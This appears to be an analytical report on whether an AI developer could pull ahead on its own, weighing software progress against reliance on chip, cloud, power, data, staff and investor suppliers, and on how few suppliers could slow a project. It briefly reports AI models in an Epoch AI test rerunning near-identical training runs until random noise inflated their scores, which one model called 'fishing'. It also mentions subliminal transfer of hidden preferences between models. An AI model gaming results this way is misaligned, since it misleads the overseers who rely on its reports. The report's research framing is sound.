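Cotra estimates that software now provides 75–83% of Anthropic's progress. If the computing power Anthropic uses for training stopped growing, the direct loss would be only the remaining 17–25%, so the company would still be improving faster than it was two years ago. However, this calculation assumes that its researchers would keep getting more chips for their experiments, and Anthropic makes none of its own hardware.

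Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that those chips explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out growth in training computing power as the cause, but that is different from the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, a sensible company also gives them several times more computing power, because otherwise their new ideas would have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli used a model in which software progress is proportional to effort^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, effort accounts for 55% of the acceleration they produce. AI's share of the total acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to 44%, and research computing power accounts for 36%. One Anthropic researcher had told METR that writing code was no longer a limit, and that the only limits now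 were ideas and computing power.

For these figures, Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic could get extra research computing power at a constant cost. In practice, it has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. But for AI's share to return to 80%, the cost of extra computing power would have to rise about 2.5-fold every time Anthropic doubled the amount. That is far steeper than the 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026, although rental prices don't include the business a company loses when it takes chips from customers.

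Anthropic was buying a lot more computing power at the time. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of this went to research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities before METR reached any conclusion.

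This growth in spending makes the acceleration a poor test of whether chips set a ceiling. If effort grew tenfold while research computing power stayed the same, the production function would give a speed of 2.4 with *p* at −0.4 and 3.2 with *p* at 0. If research computing power also grew fourfold, the speeds would be 6.1 and 6.3, too close for any current measurement to distinguish. The difference would become visible only if a company's researchers kept getting more help from AI while their supply of chips stopped growing.

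*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli's explanation for the finding is that Anthropic can keep adding research computing power as it needs more. If so, METR expects the suppliers to deliver, and its finding doesn't count against Hanson's side because it gives no reason to think that Anthropic could do without them.

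### Research without human researchers

METR studied people working with AI, but a full software-only explosion needs AI to do the research itself. Epoch AI had published a test of this a month earlier, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Owen and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to each invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training, a task that human researchers had recently completed. They compared the results with the human researchers' method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper describing that method.

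Each model had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments, equivalent to eight chips running for about two weeks. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Sol also seemed to have copied the useful parts of its method from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made their scores look better, which Fable 5 described in its notes as fishing.

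The models therefore wasted much of their computing power, the input that is supposed to be scarce in a software explosion. With better judgement about what to test, they could have learned more from the same chips, which supports Forethought's view that intelligence can partly replace experiments. But Epoch AI's result doesn't show how much chips limit a good researcher, because these two models ran short of good ideas before they ran short of computing power.

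Newer models did better but still fell short, even though their training had probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. The models evidently had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. But Epoch AI has tried only one research question so far, and it stressed that models have improved very fast over the past year.

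*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate test with a similar outcome. AI agents spent six days working on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both pieces of research.

These results are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, because an agent that can do all the engineering saves a human researcher a lot of time even if it can't choose what to build. But they also show that the loop still needs skilled people, who are an outside input. A company that stopped buying chips today and tried to pull ahead on software alone would have to keep its researchers, and its rivals could try to hire them.

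## How much does frontier AI depend on TSMC, ASML and other chip suppliers?

Better software gets more out of the chips a project already has, but every leading AI company is also trying to get more chips. Nvidia, Google and Amazon compete to supply them, but TSMC manufactures the main AI chips of all three, using machines from ASML. Three companies make nearly all the memory that sits beside those chips.

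| Step | Largest supplier and rough share | Time to expand | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, over 60% of AI computing power | 2–3 years for a new chip | Google, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom |
| Manufacture | TSMC, about 70% of contract chipmaking | 3–5 years for a new plant at full output | Samsung, Intel |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 30% more capacity planned for 2027 | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, over half | 2–4 years for a new plant | Samsung, Micron |
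| Advanced packaging | TSMC, most of it | About 2 years for a new plant | Intel, ASE, Amkor |

The design share is Epoch AI's estimate, and the manufacturing and memory shares are for 2025. TSMC's share is much higher for the most advanced chips than for contract chipmaking overall.

### Designing and printing the chip

Nvidia's engineers lay out billions of transistors using software mostly from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and send the finished design to TSMC. Many customers stay with Nvidia because they have written so much software for its chips. But several companies can design a good AI chip, so dependence on Nvidia is the easiest to reduce.

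TSMC makes chips in plants called fabs, where it builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. The industry labels each new generation of the process with a smaller length, so 2-nanometre chips are newer than 3-nanometre ones. Nenni (2026), in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, sees no competition for TSMC's 3-nanometre process among foundries, which make chips for other companies. Nenni hopes that Intel, Samsung and perhaps the Japanese newcomer Rapidus will offer real alternatives at 2 nanometres.

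Customers can't switch foundries quickly even when an alternative exists. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that adopting a new chip process takes about five years, because the customer has to learn the process, try it with test chips, and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity.

TSMC expects its revenue to grow about 44% in 2026, but it still can't meet demand. In October, Wei said that customers kept raising their orders as fast as TSMC expanded, so it was impossible to tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). The world's AI computing power has been growing much faster than TSMC's revenue, at about 3.3-fold a year, partly because each new chip does more and partly because AI has taken wafers that would otherwise have gone into other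 products.

AI chip production can't keep growing for much longer by taking wafers from other products. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. If TSMC stopped making everything else, this category could grow by only about 47%, since 1/0.68 is 1.47. The whole AI industry is nearing the same limit that a single project faces when its share of supply approaches 100%.

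TSMC also makes its own forecast of demand rather than adding up its customers' estimates. Wei told analysts in July that each customer tells the truth about how many chips it needs, but that the sum of those numbers is not the true total. Before it commits money, TSMC sends teams to American data centres to check on construction and power. If an AI company became convinced that it was about to take off, it would have to persuade TSMC to build plants for demand that did not yet exist, or pay for them in advance.

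Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Inside each one, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Glass would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. Nikon and Canon in Japan sell older kinds of lithography machine but not this one.

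ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Together, the two increases would raise capacity by 69%. ASML now says this will not be enough to meet demand in either year and is looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, 2026, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*). Some customers are already eager to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

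A shortage of these machines affects growth in chip production much more than it affects current production. Chipmakers keep old machines running for many years, so each new one adds to the total. If ASML delivered nothing for a year, TSMC could keep making about as many chips as before, provided it got spare parts and repairs, but it would have trouble equipping its new fabs.

### Memory and packaging

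An AI processor wastes much of its speed if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. SK Hynix in turn depends on TSMC to make the bottom layer of its newest stacks.

Micron has estimated that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory. So as AI orders grew, memory makers had much less capacity left for phones and computers, and by 2026 memory of all kinds was scarce. On TSMC's July call, Wei said that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting the market for consumer goods and other price-sensitive products.

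Memory makers and foundries also compete for the same equipment. In January 2026, an analyst quoted by RTÉ attributed ASML's strong orders to AI demand for EUV machines to make both processors and memory. If SK Hynix buys an extra machine, TSMC may have to wait longer for one.

Having more suppliers has not meant lower prices in 2026. TSMC, which has almost no competition for its most advanced work, kept about 66 cents of every dollar of revenue after direct production costs in the third quarter. The memory industry has three competing suppliers, yet TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked in July about being jealous of a memory company that kept 86 cents. Competition does little to hold prices down when every plant is full, because no supplier has spare output to undercut the others.

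TSMC could probably charge more than it does. Wei said that suddenly raising prices four- or fivefold would drive customers out of business, and that TSMC wants them to succeed and to trust it. But its restraint may have limits. Supply chain sources said the company was becoming more explicit about its bargaining power by October (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*).

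Advanced packaging joins a processor to its memory before they go into a server. In the most common method for AI chips, TSMC mounts them side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring, so that data can move between them quickly. Packaging used to be a cheap last step, but Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. Wei welcomed a rival packaging method from Intel, because customers who can get their chips packaged elsewhere will buy more wafers from TSMC.

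The number of finished chips depends on whichever step has the least capacity:

finished chips = min(processors, memory sets, packaging slots).

Suppose suppliers can make 130 processors, 110 sets of memory and 100 packages a day, which limits them to 100 finished chips. If an AI company pays to double the packaging capacity, output rises only to 110, because memory is now the limit. To reach 200, the company would have to expand all three steps, and it would get there only when the slowest expansion was finished. Taking over one supplier therefore does little to free a project from supply limits unless the other suppliers have plenty of spare capacity.

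### Why money alone does not copy these suppliers

Money does little to expand chip supply in the short run, even for TSMC, which has more experience of building advanced fabs than anyone else. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, and it plans to invest $60–64 billion this year, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years combined. But on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), CEO C.C. Wei said that a new fab still takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Developing a new process as well brings the total to five to seven years.

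Some of the shortage comes from TSMC's caution, since it could have started building more fabs earlier. A buyer with enough cash might overcome that caution by guaranteeing to pay for the chips whether or not it needed them. But the extra chips would still take several years to arrive.

Much of the slow second stage is tuning. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin it. If each of 1,000 steps independently spoiled 0.1% of chips, about 37% would survive. Engineers reduce these losses by adjusting one machine after another, and much of what they learn isn't written down.

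In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how much this unwritten knowledge matters. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a given machine from causing a certain fault. Cotra replied that companies could profitably train AI on that knowledge before it was lost, and that a very capable AI might work out the rest by experiment.

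Cotra's reply is plausible for an AI with access to a working fab. But TSMC owns the fabs and the records of what went wrong in them, and it has little reason to share either with a customer that wants to replace it. Without that access, an AI company would have to learn from mistakes on its own machines, and each trial wafer takes months to pass through a fab.

ASML is even harder to copy because it is mainly an assembler. One of its EUV machines has about 100,000 parts, and the company buys from roughly 5,000 suppliers, many of which make custom parts for it that nobody else uses. Researchers began serious work on EUV lithography in the 1990s, and chipmakers first used it in large-scale production around 2019. Anyone copying ASML would benefit from knowing that the method works, but would also need their own version of Zeiss, which makes the machines' mirrors. ASML never tried to make the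 mirrors itself, and in 2016 it agreed to pay €1 billion for just under a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that does.

### Attempts to get free

AI companies have taken over more of chip design than of any other step in making chips. Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for more than a decade with help from Broadcom, and now supplies them to outside customers including Anthropic. Amazon designs Trainium chips, and the third generation, released in late 2025, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process. OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy enough OpenAI-designed chips to draw 10 gigawatts of power, beginning in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. Anthropic has discussed a custom chip with Samsung.

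A company that designs its own chips can fit them to its models and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin or waiting for Nvidia's products. It still needs a foundry, memory and packaging, so it has to wait for capacity at TSMC, where Nvidia is one of the largest customers. Anthropic's talks with Samsung are unusual because a chip made by Samsung would avoid TSMC as well, though Samsung also buys its EUV machines from ASML.

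TSMC's plants in Arizona address a different risk, that an earthquake, blockade or war could stop production in Taiwan. The first plant has been producing chips since late 2024. TSMC has finished building the second, is installing its machines, and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. By January 2026 it had started work on a third and was seeking permits for a fourth and for a packaging plant, according to Focus Taiwan. In July it added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion, though Wei gave no schedule for spending the added money.

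These plants reduce American buyers' dependence on Taiwan's safety but not on TSMC. They also lag behind TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The second Arizona fab will start making 3-nanometre chips nearly five years after TSMC began producing them in volume in Taiwan in late 2022. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because production staff there can work closely with its researchers. It is building 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants on the island over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad.

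Elon Musk has the most ambitious plan to escape dependence on outside chip suppliers. Tesla and SpaceX propose to build Terafab, a chip complex in Grimes County, Texas, to secure chips for themselves and for xAI, Musk's AI developer (Yu, *Inside Terafab*, 2026). The first phase would cost $16.8 billion and the whole complex up to $119 billion (News.at, *Musks Mega-Fabrik*, 2026). That first phase is about a quarter of what TSMC is investing this year, but the whole complex could cost more than TSMC invested in the previous three years combined.

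Terafab's target for test chips is 2027, and its overall timeline points to 2028, according to *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026). In October 2026, though, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still described it as a proposal. By Wei's figures, a fab that started construction in autumn 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. A pilot line could produce a few test chips much sooner, but a leading AI project needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

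By October, Musk's companies were also talking to TSMC about working together on Terafab. Wei said that various arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to operate the plant. If Musk accepts, Terafab might get its chips sooner and closer to home, but it would still depend on TSMC's engineers. Otherwise, it would have to develop their expertise itself or get it from another chipmaker. In either case, it would have to join the queue for ASML's machines behind customers who have been buying them for years.

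### A few firms that rely on many countries

An AI project today needs the cooperation of perhaps half a dozen chip suppliers, most of which it can negotiate with. Hanson wrote about dependence on a worldwide division of labour, and Yudkowsky about an AI that could avoid or outgrow that dependence, but neither said much about how few companies might supply the inputs that are hardest to produce.

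Dependence on a few suppliers makes some routes to a local takeoff easier. A project might reach an exclusive agreement with TSMC or SK Hynix, which it couldn't do with the whole world economy. In 2023, Apple reportedly took nearly all of TSMC's first 3-nanometre output, which gave its phones and laptops a head start on rivals. An AI company that did the same with a new generation of AI chips would get a lead that competitors couldn't close by spending more, at least until TSMC had built more capacity.

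Dependence on a few suppliers also makes it easier to slow a project by withholding supplies. A project turned down by one of thousands of ordinary suppliers can buy from another, but if ASML turned down TSMC, no other company could take ASML's place. A few boards of directors, and the governments that regulate their companies, could therefore slow a project that worried them. If the project could buy everything it needed from thousands of suppliers, a huge number of people would have to act together to slow it.

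So far these suppliers have mostly kept the leading AI projects close together by selling to all of them. Wei says that nearly every AI company works with TSMC, and TSMC would take a large risk by tying its future to one of them. ASML's history suggests that even owning part of a supplier doesn't secure exclusive access. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung together agreed to buy 23% of ASML and help pay for EUV research. ASML kept the results available to every chipmaker, and Intel, which had bought the largest stake, later fell behind TSMC in using EUV machines.

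Buying a supplier outright would be even harder. TSMC made about $24 billion in profit in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure, so its owners would want a very high price. Taiwan's government would also have to agree to give up control of its most important company.

Even an AI company that owned TSMC, ASML and all three memory makers would be far from self-sufficient. ASML's machines contain mirrors and lasers from Germany and light sources from San Diego. TSMC also needs equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to pattern wafers, and a large share of the world's wafers. An analyst on TSMC's October call listed an insulating film used inside chip packages among the materials that might delay AI chips. Nearly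 all of that film comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company.

To keep buying chips, a project has to stay on good terms with a handful of companies. A project that wanted to make its own would have to replace those companies and the thousands of specialised suppliers behind them, in at least half a dozen countries. Hanson's argument about the division of labour applies almost fully to replacing these suppliers, but much less to buying from them. Ajinomoto, for example, makes a film used in chip packaging. It has no particular reason to care which AI company ends up with the chips, and it will sell the film to whoever packages them.

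## What do AI companies need from cloud partners, power suppliers, data owners, staff and investors?

AI chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling, and most AI companies pay others to install and house them. AI companies also need data, ideas, staff and money. Far more companies can supply each of these than can make advanced chips, but a few very large companies supply several of them at once.

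### Renting computing power

In an amended filing of 2 November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Totals from October were lower because they left out some leases and later deals. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within a year of the end of September, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion is less certain because it covers arrangements that can end early or depend on conditions.

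The table shows the largest commitments, mostly from Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Lender |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | Investor, sells Claude, rival |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Rival, through xAI |
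| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Investor, sells Claude, rival |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Investor, sells Claude, rival |

None of the five suppliers accounts for more than a fifth of the total, so Anthropic doesn't depend on any one of them for most of its computing power. It would still have trouble replacing one with the others. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic has asked cloud providers for more capacity than they were willing to supply, and that its contracts don't guarantee that capacity will be delivered when Anthropic wants it.

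The cloud companies also bring in customers. Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so Anthropic pays these companies fees on nearly half of its sales. Anthropic warned in its filing that they could learn about its business and computing needs, Forlini reports. A cloud company that sees an AI developer's orders for computing might guess when a large training run is coming, which makes it hard for the developer to improve its AI in secret.

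An AI company that rents computing capacity and grows faster than it planned has to pay extra. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, about half its computing bill. It told investors that this capacity cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It blamed its operating loss of $567 million mainly on the short-term contracts and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. If the same short-term capacity had cost a third less, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit.

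Long contracts are cheaper, but they leave an AI company exposed if demand falls. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and that many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic owes much of its rent whether or not anyone uses the machines. If a fall in demand made it miss some payments, it could also default on other agreements and lose the computing power it needs to recover.

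Google has fewer of these problems because it owns much of the hardware it uses. It can move machines from customers to its own researchers without asking an outside supplier. But no start-up could easily afford to own so much. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon and $175 billion for Microsoft, which also own data centres on this scale.

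Google has also promised Anthropic a large amount of computing capacity that its own AI researchers could have used. Google evidently expects to gain more by selling this capacity to a rival than by withholding it. This is fairly strong evidence that suppliers will keep several AI projects going, at least while none of them looks likely to take over the market.

### OpenAI after exclusivity

OpenAI relied on Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider until early 2025. In October 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right to bid first for any new computing contract. According to 陆, the two companies loosened their agreement again in April 2026 so that OpenAI could offer its models and products on other platforms. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) also describes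 Microsoft giving up exclusive access. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

OpenAI has used this freedom to sign up many more suppliers. In 2025 it reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, and it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It also agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips and in return got the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD very cheaply if it met certain targets. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced a broader partnership. Amazon has since completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a roughly 5% stake, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

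Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. It received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which 陆 estimates was about 70% of its AI revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it received another $10 billion in the next quarter alone, about 11% of all its revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Driving OpenAI away would therefore cost Microsoft a lot of money. But Microsoft could rent the machines to someone else, whereas OpenAI would struggle to find as many elsewhere at short notice.

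If OpenAI built a much better model, the licence would let Microsoft use it, a right that an ordinary supplier wouldn't have. OpenAI therefore could not easily keep the gain to itself. Microsoft is also developing its own models and released seven in June 2026. OpenAI depends much less on Microsoft than it did in 2024, but it depends on outside computing power as much as ever.

### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, less than 2% of the world's total. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The world can generate that much, but getting it to particular sites soon enough is difficult.

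Even this increase might be too small for AI's current rate of growth. If AI facilities used 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, three quarters of the projected increase would bring their use to about 490 by 2030, growth of 37% a year. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At these rates, AI's computing power could grow about 1.9-fold a year, far less than the recent 3.3-fold. Starting from 150 terawatt-hours instead would lower the figure to 1.8-fold. So either AI companies will find more electricity than the IEA expects or their growth will slow.

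A company choosing where to build can compare hundreds of electricity suppliers, but once it has built, it usually depends on one local grid. The IEA found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and it expects some never to open. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a company has under contract from capacity that has power and permits. Its analyst thought Anthropic had more room for delays than a smaller AI company because it had spread its contracts among several providers.

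Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. In 2024 xAI brought in mobile gas turbines to start its Colossus data centre in Memphis before the grid could supply enough power. But three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most large gas turbines, and they have orders for years ahead. Developers who build gas plants therefore wait for equipment instead, and they also need a pipeline and have to buy fuel.

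Solar panels with batteries need no fuel deliveries, so they come closest to the dam at Birch, the imaginary self-sufficient research station, but they take up a lot of land. If panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, a data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock needs at least four gigawatts of panels, plus enough batteries for nights and cloudy weeks. Google moved towards owning its power supply in December 2025, when its parent company agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of energy projects and data centres, for $4.75 billion.

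### Licensed, contracted and users' data

Developers trained early large language models mostly on text they had copied from the public web without paying for it. Millions of people owned that text, so no single owner had much power over a developer. Large owners have since begun to charge. In 2024 Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a five-year deal with News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million.

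In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge had already ruled that the company could legally train on books it had bought. The settlement was very large for a copyright case, but Anthropic spent about as much on computing every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

AI companies also pay contractors to find experts who write difficult problems and grade models' answers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of one of the largest contractors, Scale AI, for about $14 billion. OpenAI and Google then moved work away from Scale because they did not want a company half-owned by a rival to see what they were training their models to do. They could switch because other contractors offered similar services. There is no such alternative to ASML, the only supplier of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced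 chips.

Users' conversations are another source of data. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking ordinary users to let it train on their chats, though business customers usually don't allow this. If the leading company has more users, it can learn more from them, which widens its lead.

Developers now also use their own models to produce a lot of training material. A model can attempt millions of programming or mathematics problems and learn from the answers that a computer confirms are right. This makes developers less dependent on data owners but more dependent on chips, because every attempt takes computing power.

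### Published ideas and copied models

Leading AI companies publish less about their best models than they used to, but they still learn from what others publish. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and described how it had trained the model. Anyone with enough chips could then run R1 or build on it. Several other companies, most of them Chinese, release capable open-weight models, but the best of these are some months behind the leading private ones.

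Yudkowsky doubted in 2008 that AIs could trade what they had learned, and developers have since tested this by training one model on another's answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into a chatbot called Alpaca, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and it sounded a lot like the OpenAI model. But Berkeley researchers found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that such copies mostly picked up the style of the model they imitated and improved little at tasks their examples didn't cover.

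Copying worked much better with more and richer examples. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, many of which showed R1's reasoning step by step. One of the Alibaba models then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same model by trial and error instead. Because the skill was transferred between models from different companies, this result supports Hanson's view that AI developers would be able to share content.

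Yudkowsky was right about part of what a model learns, though. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but generally only if both had started from the same underlying model. So models do have something like the private language Yudkowsky described, but they also share ordinary text and code, which can carry a great deal of useful skill from one to another.

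AI companies try to stop others from copying their own models. Their terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competitor, and several companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This kind of copying requires access to the model, so a company can protect its best model by not releasing it, but it then gives up the revenue from that model.

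### Skilled staff

Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff and $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen. Staff cost less than chips but are harder to keep. Many of the leading developers are in California, which doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join. SignalFire, an investment firm, found in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

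Anthropic gives its employees a special class of shares that they lose if they join a rival (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). These shares carry votes on a few matters but no right to any money, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they probably do little to keep staff. A researcher who leaves for a rival loses a small say in how Anthropic is run and takes knowledge that could save the rival months of work.

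AI already does much of the coding at leading companies, though people still choose most of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If it succeeded, Anthropic would depend much less on skilled people. Its discoveries would also no longer spread through researchers leaving for competitors, although someone might steal the models. But the models replacing those researchers would run on rented chips, so Anthropic would need even more from its cloud partners.

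### Investors and lenders

By late October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Its operations had brought in only $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of the year, so nearly all of this reserve came from investors. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in a public share sale that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* describes as a record.

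The October reserve alone could cover almost twice the computing commitments due within a year, but the bills rise after that. If nearly half of the $895 billion falls due by the end of 2030, Anthropic will owe roughly $100 billion a year on average. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to $68 billion at an annual rate, and that also has to pay for staff and everything else. Anthropic will therefore need to keep growing quickly, keep finding investors, or cancel some contracts.

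Some of Anthropic's money comes from its suppliers and has conditions attached. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of rent for its equipment. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13%, which would make the debt about $1.90 billion. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and some of Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity arrives. A late delivery could therefore leave Anthropic short of both chips and money.

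These investors have little formal control. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold shares without votes, and its founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Selling shares to the public has also made Anthropic less dependent on a few rich suppliers for money. Google can pay for much more of its growth from advertising profits, but its parent company also borrows. In February 2026, the parent sold 100-year bonds.

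Chip suppliers might charge an AI company more if they expect a takeoff, but an investor who expects the company to become enormously valuable has a reason to offer it more money. The investor also has to believe that the company will still pay its shareholders once it no longer needs them, and holders of non-voting shares have few ways to make it pay.

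## What happens when an AI developer is cut off from its suppliers?

No government has ever cut a leading AI company off from all its suppliers, so nobody knows exactly what would happen. Chinese AI developers are the closest example. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what they can buy, and some of its allies have joined in. Four years later, China's largest AI chip designer produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, but the best Chinese models are just months behind the American ones.

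### Controls with gaps in them

Before US export controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. In August 2022 the US government restricted sales of software for designing chips with the newest type of transistor, one of the first steps listed in Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). Much broader rules on 7 October stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, according to the think tank CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). The rules also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping Chinese plants make certain advanced chips.

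CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the United States first blocked exports of chips, then of the software and machines for making chips, and finally of the components for building those machines. Each later step closed off a way around the previous one, since a country that can't buy chips can try to make them, and one that can't buy the machines can try to build them.

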